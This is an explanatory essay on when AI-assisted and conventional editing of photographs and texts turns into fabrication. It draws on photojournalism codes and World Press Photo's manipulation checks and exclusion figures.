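# Where assistance ends and fabrication begins in content made by people with AI

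## What is the difference between helping with a picture or text and faking it?

People have altered photographs for about as long as they have taken them, and have edited each other's writing for much longer. Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of this work. It can sharpen a picture, remove an object from it, correct a sentence or write a whole passage. Much of this is ordinary editing, which gives the audience the same information in a clearer form. Some of it is fabrication, which gives the audience false information about what happened or how the work was made. The problem is that the same program, and sometimes the same button, does both.

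A press photographer has a badly lit picture of a politician leaving a courthouse. She brightens it so that readers can make out the politician's face, then removes a distracting bystander from the edge of the frame. Brightening the picture makes the scene easier to see, but removing the man changes who appears to have been there. She may be right that he doesn't matter to the story, but she is guessing, and her picture will mislead anyone who later wants to know who stood near the politician.

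If a witness to a road accident writes, with a few spelling mistakes, that a car came round the corner and didn't stop, a program can correct the spelling without changing the account. If someone then asks the program to make the paragraph clearer, it might write that a dark car took the corner at speed. That reads better, but the witness never mentioned a colour or a speed, and an investigator who looks for a dark car would be relying on a detail the program made up.

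*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) notes that AI help with writing can alter a text's form or its content, and the witness's paragraph underwent both kinds of change. Spelling is a matter of form, while the dark car is content. The paper also mentions AI that refines a draft's logic and flow, which is harder to classify. Adding "because" between two of the witness's sentences makes the text flow better, but it also adds a causal claim that the witness never made.

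### Record, illustration, opinion

Whether an edit deceives anyone depends a lot on what the maker presents the work as. People present a record, such as a news photograph, transcript or witness statement, as evidence of what happened or what somebody said. An illustration shows an idea, sets a mood or fills a space on the page, and its maker doesn't ask anyone to believe the scene took place. An opinion piece gives the author's judgement and a case for it.

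Alexander Plaum writes in *The Visual AI Revolution That Isn't Yet*, published by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's DW Innovation, that a news picture conveys "this happened, someone was there, this is evidence." An illustration doesn't imply this, and Plaum mentions two outlets that use AI images for illustration and are open about it, the Slovak newspaper Dennik N and the American site The Bulwark. He also mentions the Manila Bulletin, which in 2025 ran a comic-style AI picture of athletes although real photographs were available. That choice may be open to criticism, but it wasn't fakery, because a comic-style picture is unlikely to mislead anyone about what happened.

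The same edit can therefore be harmless in one place and deceptive in another. *New tools in Photoshop elicit warning*, an article from NNA, a trade association of American newspapers, describes a designer whose stock picture is too narrow for an advertisement. Photoshop can widen it by making up more trees, or more New York buildings behind a family, without harming anyone who reads the advertisement. If the same buildings are added to a news picture of a street after an earthquake, readers will think that houses survived which may never have existed. People seem to recognize this difference without formal rules. A participant in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how creators credit AI on social media, had used AI to stretch magazine images to fit a layout and thought the edits too minor to disclose. Viewers in the study worried about fabrication mainly in news and informational posts.

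For *The Integrity of the Image* (2014), Campbell gathered answers from 45 people in photography and news organisations in 15 countries on behalf of World Press Photo, the foundation that runs a large photojournalism contest. News organisations let editors alter a picture for illustration as long as the credit or caption calls it a "photo-illustration" or something similar. Fashion had no policies, and the prevailing attitude was that anything goes.

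If a program suggests a harsher adjective for a columnist's verdict on a minister, she can adopt it if she agrees with it, because the column only has to express her opinion. A witness, though, can't accept a suggestion to call a car "dark" unless he saw a dark car. Any quotations and statistics in the column still have to be accurate.

Many works are hard to place in either category. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes how Rhiannon Morgan's rare skin condition vanished from a workplace photograph after an AI edit. BBC Wales tested AI tools and found that several removed visible differences from images. Someone editing a staff portrait may see the changes as flattering, but Morgan evidently no longer recognised herself in the picture. When maker and audience disagree like this, the audience's reading matters more for deception, because the audience forms a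 belief based on the image.

### Toning, compositing, staging and the original

Photojournalists worked through most of these problems before AI, so their vocabulary is useful here. Toning means changing the brightness, contrast or colour of a photograph without moving, adding or deleting anything in it. The courthouse photographer was toning when she brightened the politician's face. Toning is usually innocent, but it can make a scene look more horrific without adding any object to it. Campbell lists a Swiss tabloid that in 1997 changed a pool of water at the site of the Luxor massacre in Egypt into a stream of blood.

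Compositing means adding, removing or rearranging things within a picture, or joining several pictures into one. Removing a bystander counts, because something has to fill the space where he stood.

Staging means arranging or directing a scene so that the audience takes it for something that happened unprompted. Campbell's early examples include Alexander Gardner's American Civil War pictures of dead soldiers at Gettysburg. A posed portrait isn't staging if everyone can see that the sitter is posing. Staging happens before the photo is taken, so a picture can mislead even if the camera file is unaltered.

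An editor needs an original to compare the edited work with in order to catch excessive toning or any compositing. For a photograph this is the camera file. For a text it might be the interview recording or the author's own draft. Campbell thinks digital cameras have weakened the idea of an original. Each element of a camera's sensor measures only red, green or blue light, and software computes the other two values from neighbouring elements. In his diagram, readings of 38, 42, 44 and 36 around a gap are averaged to fill in the missing value, 40. Two thirds of the colour values in a digital photograph come from calculations like this one, and Campbell concludes that there is no original image any more, only data that software has to process.

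He's right about the image, but this matters less than it seems to. The camera file still records what the sensor measured, and the computed 40 comes from four readings of the same scene at the same instant. If a man stood outside the courthouse, the light he reflected is in the file, and an editor who compares the file with the published picture will see that he was removed.

Texts vary more in whether they have an original to compare against. The witness's first paragraph can serve as one. An essay that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request has no original beyond the request, so someone has to check its claims against the world instead.

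### How a model fills a gap

A generative edit, in which a trained model produces new pixels or words, is not necessarily a fake. A chatbot asked to fix the spelling in a witness's paragraph will typically write out the whole paragraph again, including the words that were already correct. Those words usually stay the same, but nothing guarantees this, whereas a traditional spell-checker flags one word and leaves the others alone.

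Developers train language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. They train many image models to restore pictures spoiled with random noise. Both kinds of model fill a gap with what is likely to go there, based on the training data and whatever surrounds the gap. A language model may add a colour to the car in an accident report because such reports often describe the car. When someone removes a bystander from a photo, the camera has not recorded the wall behind them, so an image model fills the space with a typical wall. These additions are often close to the truth, but they don't come from a record of the actual car or wall, and a wrong one looks just as finished as a right one.

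In June 2026, staff at the Norwegian magazine Se og Hør used an AI tool to make a grainy photograph of an inmate in Oslo prison clearer. According to Digi.no's *Se og Hør forbyr KI-redigering etter Høiby-tabben*, the edit gave the man six fingers and moved his tattoos, and the magazine pulled the story within minutes. The staff had only wanted a clearer picture, but the tool had to invent detail that the photograph lacked. Removing an object can also add something false. TechSpot's *Adobe Photoshop new "Harmonize" tool uses AI to blend images* describes earlier attempts to erase an object that sometimes put an unrelated one in its place. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, said its 2025 update reduced this fault.

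### Three complaints that people run together

When somebody calls an AI-assisted work fake, they may mean that its content is false, which doesn't require anyone to have lied. The courthouse without its bystander is false in this sense, and so is the dark car. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, define disinformation by the intention to deceive. That's a sensible definition, but it would clear the Norwegian magazine completely, even though the tattoos were in the wrong place whatever anyone intended.

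Or they may mean that the content is true but somebody has misdescribed how it was made. Plaum's article describes a hypothetical journalist who finds a secret prison on satellite images and rebuilds a cell in 3D from an eyewitness's description. Suppose the model is accurate in every detail. She can honestly publish it as a reconstruction, but if she calls it a photograph, readers will wrongly believe that a camera got inside and give the picture far more weight than they would give one person's memory. Much staging misleads in the same way. Gardner's soldiers really were dead, but viewers were wrong about how the scene had come together.

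Germani and Spitale are most convincing on the difference between these two complaints. They argue that synthetic content isn't necessarily false, since a model can produce accurate teaching material and a person can write harmful lies without AI. So a label saying how content was made can't correct it, and labelling the witness's paragraph "AI-assisted" would leave the dark car in it.

The remaining complaint is that the credited author didn't do the work. Germani and Spitale discuss *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under the invented name Jianwei Xun. He later revealed that parts of it came from the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. He had selected and edited those passages and woven them into his own, and he says nobody could now tell who wrote what. A reader might accept every argument in the book and still feel cheated, though inventing a philosopher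 also misled readers about how the book was made, so the missing work isn't the only possible reason. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay is a simpler example. Every date in the essay may be right, but the student still gets credit for work they didn't do.

Assistance becomes fabrication mainly when the content is false or someone misdescribes how it was made. Credit has its own rules, on plagiarism, ghostwriting and exams, and matters here only when the audience relies on the byline as evidence, as it does with a witness statement.

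### Why "was AI used?" settles so little

Whether anybody used AI is a poor test for fabrication, partly because the answer is so often yes. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026) cites industry analyses in which up to 74% of newly published web pages contain some AI-generated content. Even if the true figure is a good deal lower, the test doesn't sort the web very well. Germani and Spitale describe a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, after which editors choose, rewrite and check everything. Knowing that this newsroom used AI would hardly help readers decide whether to believe the article.

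*REAL Rating* proposes replacing the yes-or-no answer with a graded scale of AI involvement, much as the car industry replaced the term "self-driving" with levels of human intervention. The scale is an improvement, but it still measures how much AI was used, which doesn't determine whether the result misleads people. The witness's paragraph contained only a few words from a model, but they were the words that mattered, whereas the reconstructed prison cell could come entirely from a model and mislead nobody.

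*AI Tool Guidelines Permitted vs. Flagged Features* (2025), from the Canadian photographers' association CAPA, sorts Photoshop features by whether using them adds Content Credentials, signed data attached to a file that records its origin and edits. It lists the Remove tool as safe with the generative setting off, but flags it with the setting on or automatic. With either setting, removing a bystander from a photo taken at a courthouse misleads readers about who was there.

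The word "AI" isn't used consistently enough to separate helping from faking. Adobe automatically attaches AI metadata when someone uses its generative tools, but not when they use what it calls "traditional AI-powered features." Photographers can't always tell which is which. Editor and Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns* reported that in November 2026 The New York Times asked its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027, out of concern that the program's AI might change a picture without the photographer noticing.

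Asking whether AI was used is still useful. It is the right question when somebody passes off a wholly generated image as a photograph, and Germani and Spitale accept that hidden marks in AI output help platforms to spot bots and spam. A "yes" is also a decent reason to compare the picture or text with the original. A "no" is worth much less, because people can fake pictures without a computer. Campbell's history of darkroom work includes politicians' heads put on other people's bodies and political opponents removed from photographs after they fell from favour.

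## What did photojournalists' organisations allow in toning, compositing and staging?

Press photographers edited their pictures long before anyone wrote down what was allowed. In a darkroom, a printer could dodge part of a picture, shading the paper to make that area lighter, or burn it, giving the paper extra light to make that area darker. Newspapers accepted both, and relied mostly on custom to separate this kind of work from faking.

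Organisations started writing rules when computers replaced the darkroom. In 1990, as the American news agency Associated Press (AP) was moving to digital processing, its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, sent staff a memo that Nieman Reports has reprinted. "The questions may be new, but the answers all come from old values," he wrote. He told staff that AP does not alter photographs. They could still dodge, burn, crop and tone in black and white, but they could retouch only scratches and dust, had to keep colour changes minimal, and had to mention any abnormal colour in the caption.

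The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American professional body, approved its own statement in November 1990, revised it in 1991 and added it to its bylaws in 1995, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. It was worried that people could change a picture almost undetectably. The statement contains two standards that don't quite match. One forbids members to alter the content of a photograph "in any way that deceives the public", which leaves room for alterations that deceive nobody. The other, in the wording that RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation* reproduce, makes it a breach to alter the editorial content "in any degree".

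World Press Photo adopted its first rule on manipulation in 2009. The rule allowed only retouching that conformed to "currently accepted standards in the industry", and the jury decided what those standards were. Campbell points out that nobody had researched whether the industry had any. In 2014 World Press Photo began to require original camera files for entries that reached the second-to-last round, and it commissioned Campbell to find out what the standards were. It held an international consultation in 2015 and revised its rules for the 2016 contest. Those rules still apply, according to World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters*.

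### What Campbell found

Campbell approached 95 people in the 19 countries with the most entrants in the 2014 contest. The 45 who replied included photo directors and senior editors at leading news organisations and wire services, people at photo agencies, and experts in digital forensics. He interviewed some of them, emailed others, and collected written codes from around the world. Some respondents asked him not to identify them or their employers, so he gives only their nationalities.

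The organisations all considered it unacceptable to add content to a news or documentary picture or to remove content from one. They all accepted cropping, dodging, burning, colour adjustment and conversion to greyscale, provided the changes were "minor" and not "excessive". Few worked from written rules. Campbell received only two written policies from organisations outside North America, and many photo departments relied on habit or on the convictions of whoever was in charge.

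Respondents could not say where minor changes end and excessive ones begin. They judged case by case and gave a lot of weight to how the photographer had seen the scene.

The study is good evidence of what senior editors thought the rule was, but weaker evidence of what photographers did. An editor who tolerates the occasional removal of a lamp post is unlikely to mention it to World Press Photo, and the people who didn't reply may have had looser standards. Campbell accepts that his conclusion depends on the number of responses. A few months after he published, the contest's jury disqualified more than a fifth of the final-round entries for manipulation, according to British Journal of Photography's *World Press Photo head Lars Boering on introducing stringent new Ethics Code* (2016). Either many photographers disagreed with the editors, or they didn't think that tidying up a picture counted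 as manipulation.

### Naming tools and naming outcomes

The NPPA's code of ethics restricts edits according to their effect on the audience and doesn't list forbidden tools. Photographers must maintain the integrity of a picture's "content and context", and must not manipulate images in any way that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects. Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies* (2013), a collection of American news organisations' policies, includes guidance that matches the code.

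In January 2026, the NPPA condemned the White House for posting an altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, whom officers had arrested over a protest in a Minnesota church. The Homeland Security secretary had posted the original, in which Armstrong looks calm. Half an hour later, the White House posted a version in which she is crying, as PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026) reported. Under the NPPA's code, it doesn't matter which program added the tears. A White House official called the picture a meme, which might be a decent defence of a cartoon but not of a realistic picture of a real arrest.

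Associated Press' *Telling the Story* restricts both techniques and outcomes. Photographers may use techniques such as cropping, dodging, burning and normal toning, but only as far as clear and accurate reproduction requires. They may not change density (roughly, how dark an area is), contrast, colour or saturation in a way that substantially alters the original scene. They can't blur a background or burn it down until it disappears.

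AP also forbids its photographers to remove red eye. The red comes from the camera's flash reflecting off the back of the eye, and nobody in the room saw it, so removing it arguably makes the portrait more accurate. AP presumably has the rule because it would rather not have photographers deciding which parts of a picture are errors.

Reuters, another international news agency, was the most specific about tools. Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers* covered its new list of rules in January 2007, and Sterile Eye's *Rules of Manipulation* (2011) reproduces a version of it. Photographers could crop, make minor colour corrections, burn subtly, and sharpen with one exact setting (300%, radius 0.3, threshold 0). They could not use the airbrush, the eraser, blurring or automatic levels, which let the program choose the brightness range. They could use the cloning tool,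 which copies one part of a picture over another, only to remove dust. In an explanation that CBS News carried, Reuters said it had "zero tolerance" for any other cloning.

A photographer on deadline can follow a list like this without having to imagine what readers will think, but the list can go out of date as software changes. Campbell notes that in 2014 the Reuters list still didn't mention Content-Aware Fill, a Photoshop feature that covers a selected area with material resembling its surroundings. AP has dealt with this by making its rules less specific. Its older wording, which CUNY's *Photo Ethics* reproduces, named Photoshop and the cloning tool, and the current text names neither.

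Tool lists also go wrong because the same tool can be used honestly or dishonestly. A photographer who clones over a speck of dust misleads nobody, while one who pushes the permitted brightness control far enough can make a man in a doorway disappear. Reuters knew this, so it put general rules against additions, deletions and excessive darkening above its list. In its current *Standards & Values*, the agency tells journalists not to alter images beyond the methods "normally used to prepare content for editorial use". That is close to Alabiso's position in 1990. It relies largely on custom, so the standard will change if the normal methods do.

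### World Press Photo's rules, step by step

World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, the rules for the 2026 contest, allows only single-frame entries, which excludes stitched panoramas and multiple exposures. It has separate rules for what is in the frame, how it looks, and how the scene came about.

Photographers may not alter content by adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects within the frame. Moving a football closer to a player's boot is rearranging, and slimming a waist is distorting. Reversing presumably means flipping the picture left to right, which would put a wedding ring on the wrong hand.

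The rule has two exceptions. Photographers may crop out extraneous details, which leaves everything inside the new border as the camera recorded it. They may also remove sensor dust or scratches on scanned negatives, neither of which was part of the scene.

World Press Photo's examples from past contests show how strictly it interprets this. Some photographers had removed marks on a body, small objects, shadows and spots of reflected light. Others had painted in details, made a costume bigger, or copied material along the border to make the crop neat. Suppose two photographers have the same picture with half a lamp post at the edge. One crops out the post and loses a strip of pavement with it. The other keeps the pavement by cloning some wall over the post. World Press Photo allows the first picture and excludes the second, although a reader would learn about the same amount from either.

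The rules on colour are looser. Photographers may adjust it or convert the picture to greyscale, but they may not change the hue so much that the colours diverge from the originals, or change density, contrast, colour or saturation enough to obscure or eliminate information. Campbell's history includes an example of what the hue limit is meant to prevent. In 2006 the Charlotte Observer fired a photographer for turning a brownish sky behind a fireman bright orange. Darkening a crowd until it merges with the night would break the second limit.

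A photographer can remove all the colour from a picture but can't turn a brown sky orange. I think this is because anyone can see that a black-and-white picture has no colour, so nobody concludes that the sky was grey, whereas people who see an orange sky will think it was orange.

World Press Photo forbids photographers to mislead by staging or recreating events. It defines staging as arranging something to mislead the audience, and recreating as directing people to do things, or asking them to repeat what they were doing before the photographer arrived. Re-enactments can be acceptable if they serve a clear purpose and the photographer is open about them. Photographers may pose people for portraits, but not doing things they wouldn't ordinarily do, and must disclose any directions in the caption.

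A photographer can ask a fisherman to stand on the quay with his net and look at the camera, as long as she mentions in the caption that he was posing. If she asks him to haul in an empty net and presents this as the morning's catch, she has staged the picture. If the man is an accountant, posing him with a net is a problem however she captions it.

This is more lenient than World Press Photo's first code of ethics, which barred photographers from intentionally altering a scene "by re-enacting or staging events" (reproduced in Adorama's *World Press Photo Addresses Ethics of Digital Photo Manipulation*). It is also more lenient than Reuters' handbook, which forbids photographers to stage or re-enact news events, direct their subjects, or add, remove or move objects on a news assignment, whatever their intent (quoted in British Journal of Photography's *Reuters maintains dogged silence on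 allegations of ‘staged images’*).

Editors disagree most about staging, which is a little surprising, because it can deceive people as thoroughly as anything done in Photoshop. The *Standards and Guidelines* of Freelens, a German photographers' association, describe the ideal of photojournalism as the "discovered moment" and reject staging or inciting people to act. According to the Online News Association's *Photos and video*, some news outlets let photographers pose or re-enact events, while others think this is bad policy and that the caption should disclose any exceptions.

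### Four tests

World Press Photo's contest now bans compositing, judges toning by degree, and judges staging by intent and disclosure. A different group applies each rule. Under the *Judging Procedures 2026 Contest*, the organisation excludes entries with altered content, and the jury doesn't vote on whether the alteration mattered. The jury does decide whether the changes in entries with suspicious toning are significant. Fact-checkers look for staging after the jury has chosen the winners, mainly by checking the captions.

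I suspect this arrangement has a lot to do with what can be checked. An analyst who compares the camera file with the entry can see whether a shadow is missing. The comparison won't settle a toning case, because nearly every picture has some toning and the analyst can only report how much. It doesn't help with staging either, because the camera accurately recorded the fisherman hauling in his empty net. Only the people on the quay know who asked him to do it, so the organisers have to make the photographer tell them.

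The ban on compositing gives the content test, which is whether anyone added, removed or moved anything in the original. You can apply it by comparing the original with the edited file. The limits on toning give the degree test, which is whether a permitted adjustment went so far that it hid or changed information. That test also requires someone to judge what counts as information.

The effect test comes from the NPPA's rule against deceiving the public. The editor has to decide whether the audience would come to believe something false. This is what people ultimately care about, and it covers staging and miscaptioning as well as edits to the image. It's also the hardest test to apply, because the editor has to guess what strangers will believe, and the photographer who made the change will usually be convinced that it misleads nobody.

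The disclosure test, whether the audience was told what was done, appears in several places besides the rule on portraits. Alabiso wanted captions to mention abnormal colour. In 2007 Reuters wanted them to mention special lenses, such as tilt-shift lenses, which can make a real street look like a model, and to say when a photographer was on an escorted visit or organised tour. A picture from an army's guided tour of a village may be accurate, but readers should know that the army chose the village.

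World Press Photo's contest doesn't accept composites even if the caption discloses them, and Reuters' guidance to its photographers rules out composites as documentary images altogether. One good reason is that pictures get separated from their captions. Campbell describes how propagandists recirculated Ron Haviv's 1992 photographs of the Bosnian war as pictures of the conflict in Ukraine. Somebody could also strip the caption from an honestly labelled composite, which would leave a fake.

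This argument works just as well against re-enactments. Without its caption, a picture of a re-enacted arrest looks like a picture of a real one. World Press Photo could answer that some events have no other pictures, or that a re-enactment at least shows real people in a real place, but I don't think either answer fully explains why a caption is enough in one case and not in the other. Reuters avoids the inconsistency by banning re-enactments of news events, but this also excludes some legitimate documentary work.

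World Press Photo's definition of staging includes intent, but there is no separate test for it. Nobody can inspect an intention, and a photographer who directs a scene without meaning any harm misleads viewers just as much. In practice, the judgment depends on the caption. A photographer who doesn't disclose her directions breaks the rule on captions whatever she intended, and there is little to accuse her of if she does disclose them.

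### Is there a neutral original?

All of this assumes there is something to compare the finished picture with. Campbell's point about digital cameras complicates this assumption, because if every picture has been processed, an editor can't simply demand the unprocessed one.

This objection doesn't defeat the content test, as the courthouse bystander showed, but it is much more serious for toning. Somebody has to choose the white balance, contrast and amount of noise reduction for a RAW file, which stores the sensor's readings. If the photographer shoots in JPEG, the ordinary compressed format, the camera makes these choices with software written by the manufacturer's engineers, and different models make them differently. Campbell cites the photography writer Bruce Fraser, who found that most manufacturers apply steep contrast and discard about a stop of the range between dark and light. A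 stop is a doubling of the light, so this loses real detail.

An "unedited" JPEG straight from the camera can show less of the scene than the photographer's careful edit of the RAW file. For example, the JPEG might hide a man in the shadows whom the edit makes visible.

Campbell is also sceptical of the usual fallback standard, which allows whatever photographers did in the darkroom, because skilled printers could fake almost anything there. This objection is partly right but a bit unfair to Alabiso, who named particular techniques and didn't approve everything done in the darkroom. The better criticism is that even the techniques he named have no natural stopping point, since burning a corner for long enough removes anyone standing in it.

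In November 2015 Reuters asked freelancers worldwide to stop sending pictures processed from RAW files, as *Reuters raw photos ban worldwide* (2015) reported. They could still shoot RAW, but they had to shoot JPEGs at the same time and send those, with minimal changes such as cropping and correcting levels. The main choices about contrast and colour therefore come from the camera's engineers, who had never heard of the story and had no reason to make a riot look more menacing. The picture still isn't neutral, for the reasons Campbell gives, but I think the rule is worth something, even if it sometimes loses the man in the shadows.

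More generally, the degree test doesn't need a neutral original. An editor can open the camera file, try several ordinary settings, and see what appears in all of them. If a group of people is clearly visible in every reasonable version but missing from the published one, the toning removed them, even though no single version is the true one. Campbell later took much the same view when discussing the 2016 rules in *Securing the Credibility of Photojournalism*. He thinks enhancement becomes manipulation only where it obscures or eliminates backgrounds, or objects and people in them.

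The limit on hue is harder to defend. It refers to "the original colors", and if Campbell is right about the camera, there may not be any. If someone in a white coat stands under an orange street lamp, one photographer will keep the orange because that's how the street looked, while another will correct it because the coat was white. Reuters told its photographers to bring colour back to what the eye would naturally see, but that relies on the memory of the photographer, who has the greatest stake in the picture. Extreme cases, such as the brown sky in Charlotte, are still easy to judge. World Press Photo has no rule for the rest, so it leaves them to a jury.

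Juries and critics can also mistake taste for accuracy. Critics kept complaining that Paul Hansen's 2012 World Press Photo of the Year was "overcooked" even after forensic analysts had cleared it. They may have been right, but a viewer can dislike dramatic lighting without being misled by it.

Campbell's own solution is to keep a record of how the photographer made the picture instead of arguing about what the picture is. She would keep both the untouched file and the edited one with its history of changes, so that others could check the steps between them. The record wouldn't settle how much burning is too much, but people arguing about it would know how much had been done.

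### Trivial edits and misleading originals

The content test and the effect test often disagree, and some photographers have been penalised as a result. In 2010 World Press Photo disqualified Stepan Rudik for removing a detail from a picture. He had also corrected the colour, straightened the picture and darkened its edges. Those edits changed how it looked far more, but they didn't count against him. The NPPA's example of an unethical alteration, as iMediaEthics shows, is a picture in the Toledo Blade, an Ohio newspaper, from which the photographer had removed a pair of legs at the lower right. It's hard to imagine that removing the legs gave any reader a false idea of the event.

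Rules like this can punish photographers who haven't deceived anyone, which may seem at odds with the rules' purpose. Lars Boering, then head of World Press Photo, said the changes in the excluded entries were "materially small, but ethically significant", and that pictures can't serve as evidence if photographers add or remove things, even to tidy up.

I find this persuasive for news pictures, mostly because the photographer would be the one making the exceptions. If she wants the legs gone, she has to decide that they don't matter before anyone knows what questions people will later ask. The bystander outside the courthouse might turn out to be the politician's lawyer. Viewers can't review her decision, since a good removal leaves nothing to notice. A ban will sometimes punish a photographer for a harmless edit, but if photographers could remove whatever they thought unimportant, viewers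 would have to wonder whether each empty patch of pavement had really been empty.

The argument is much weaker for red eye, because everyone knows what the error is and what caused it. AP's ban on removing it achieves little besides consistency.

A picture can also pass the content test and still mislead people badly. The courthouse photographer could crop out the bystander at the edge of the frame, and readers would know no more about him than if she had erased him. Cropping out one bystander is defensible on the usual grounds that everyone knows a photograph has edges, so a crop doesn't imply that there was nobody outside them. But if she crops out two hundred protesters and leaves the politician smiling at three supporters, most readers will picture a friendly crowd, even though nothing inside the frame is false. World Press Photo lets photographers crop out only "extraneous" details,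 so somebody still has to judge what is extraneous.

Captions can do even more damage. Campbell recounts how the BBC and many people on social media illustrated the campaign for the schoolgirls kidnapped by Boko Haram in Nigeria with Ami Vitale's photographs of women in Guinea-Bissau, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping. AP tells staff to avoid generic pictures that people could mistake for pictures of the story at hand, or that could unfairly link someone to a crime.

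In 2015 World Press Photo withdrew a first prize from Giovanni Troilo's series about the Belgian city of Charleroi because he had taken one of the pictures in Molenbeek, in Brussels. An analyst could not have detected this by comparing the picture with its camera file, because the false part was the stated location.

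## How were the photo rules enforced, and what did enforcement catch?

Newspapers and news agencies have mostly enforced their rules after somebody noticed something odd in a published picture. At first, the World Press Photo contest asked for a camera file only if the judges were suspicious. Since 2014 it has asked every photographer who reaches the late rounds, and since 2016 it has published how many entries fail. The contest is probably the best evidence of how often checks catch photographers breaking the rules.

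### How the check works

As the juries narrow the field, World Press Photo asks the remaining entrants for the file that the camera recorded, under rules set out in its *Verification process*. One RAW file is enough, but a photographer who shot in JPEG has to send at least seven frames: the entry, the three before it and the three after. Smartphone users email the unedited picture straight from the phone, along with the neighbouring frames, and film photographers send unedited scans and a contact sheet. World Press Photo probably asks for seven frames because a JPEG is easy to edit and save again, while faking six neighbouring pictures with matching light and passers-by is much harder.

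Entrants who don't send the files are out. Nearly everyone does send them, and in 2016 the figure was 99%.

Two independent analysts then compare each entry with its original. According to World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?*, they load both into Photoshop as layers, resize and align them, and switch back and forth. They also use blending modes, including one that subtracts one picture from the other, so matching areas turn black. Ordinary toning leaves a broad, faint difference, but an erased object, such as a handbag, leaves a patch in its shape. The analysts look at everything at 100% scale, since small changes disappear when the picture is shrunk to fit a screen.

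To check toning, the analysts compare the histograms of the original and the entry, which chart how many pixels have each level of brightness. If the original has a range of dark greys where the entry has only black, the photographer has removed detail. The analysts can lighten the original to see what was in those shadows, such as a wall or a row of people.

Photographers caught adding or removing something have little chance to contest it. In 2016 and 2017 World Press Photo gave them 36 hours to respond to the analysts' findings, and the jury read their replies. From 2018 it excluded clear cases of cloning automatically and only informed the jury. It may now also exclude the photographer's other entries, and the 2018 rules set a five-year ban for anyone excluded twice.

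The jury still decides cases of toning. In 2016 and 2017, the jury's secretary proposed a separate motion to exclude each suspicious entry. The jurors debated each motion, and at least five of the seven had to vote for it. In the 2026 contest, the jury hears the analysts' findings just before the final round.

After the jury chooses the winners, outside researchers look for staging. They also check whether the event happened and whether the captions are right about the people, place, date and even the species of animal.

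### How many entries failed

In 2014 the jury excluded 8% of the remaining entries, according to British Journal of Photography's *Eight percent of final World Press Photo entries were manipulated and disqualified*. The next year the rate more than doubled.

The jury ruled out 20 entries in the 2015 World Press Photo contest, about a fifth of those checked. Accounts of the exact share differ because they give different totals for the entries checked. A World Press Photo spokeswoman told iMediaEthics (*World Press Photo Entries*) that the contest had requested files for 92 entries and that two photographers hadn't supplied them, which puts the share at 22%. World Press Photo's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016) put the number analysed in 2015 at 100, which makes it 20%.

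The 2016 failure rate may also have been higher than reported. TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* (2016) reported that 16% of entries had failed, though its figures of 29 out of 174, seven for cloning and 22 for extreme processing, come to nearly 17%. World Press Photo's own account lists four more exclusions for changing the hue too much. If those four are in addition to the 22, as the wording suggests, 33 entries failed, or 19%, which is barely an improvement on 2015.

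The counts for later years come from World Press Photo (2017) and its *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018) and *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024).

| Contest | Entries checked | Out for adding or removing content | Out for toning | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 22, or 26 with hue | 17%, or 19% |
| 2017 | 169 | 14 | 16 | 18% |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 | 4 | 15% |
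| 2024 | 141 | 9 | 29 | 27% |

The 2020 contest doesn't fit in the table because World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2020 Photo Contest* (2020) counts excluded photographers instead of entries and doesn't give the number of entries the analysts checked. It lists 27 photographers excluded for altered content and six for colour, and 341 entries for which the contest requested files.

Exclusions for toning varied far more than exclusions for altered content. Juries excluded under 3% of the checked entries for toning in 2018 and about 21% in 2024, while exclusions for altered content stayed between 4% and 13%. Photographers may have toned their pictures much more heavily in 2024. The rule had also changed a little. In 2018 it protected backgrounds and the things in them, and later it protected any "information" in the picture, but only against "significant" changes. A different jury also sits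 each year, and differences in taste and temperament very likely explain some of the eightfold difference.

### What the rates say about ordinary news pictures

It would be easy to conclude from the table that photographers doctor about one news picture in six. The figures don't support that.

A high share of entries can fail even when a low share of pictures has been altered. Many entries are stories, which in most years could run to ten pictures, and Gary Knight, who chaired the 2014 jury, said that one altered image had been enough to disqualify a whole story. If photographers altered 2% of their pictures at random, a ten-picture story would have about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of containing no altered picture, so about 18% of stories would fail. This isn't an estimate, because real photographers don't alter pictures at random and many entries are single pictures.

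Contest pictures aren't typical news pictures either. The contest covers nature, sport and portraits as well as news, and juries choose entries partly for how striking they look, which probably favours heavy processing. Because of the exclusions in 2015, the jury gave only two prizes instead of three in the Sports Stories category. Some photographers also make several versions of the same picture, and a few told World Press Photo in 2016 that they had sent it files meant for gallery shows. Its director, Lars Boering, said he understood how this happened, but that they had better be careful when sending work to a newspaper.

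The bias could also run the other way, because entrants know that analysts will see their files, while photographers who file to newspapers usually don't expect that. After the 2015 contest, the NPPA asked whether people were altering pictures daily or just for the competitions. Nobody can tell from the contest's figures, because nobody has run the same check on a random sample of published news pictures.

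The check does show that experienced editors can't tell when something has been skilfully removed from a photograph. Bob Martin, who was on the 2015 sports jury, told British Journal of Photography (*Image manipulation hits World Press Photo*, 2015) that there had been "very good retouching", which experts could detect only by comparing the entries with the originals. Jurors had looked at these pictures through several rounds and voted for them. A picture desk with a few minutes per photograph would be unlikely to do better. Patrick Baz of the French agency AFP, who helped to judge that year, said the culprits included some of the biggest names in photography.

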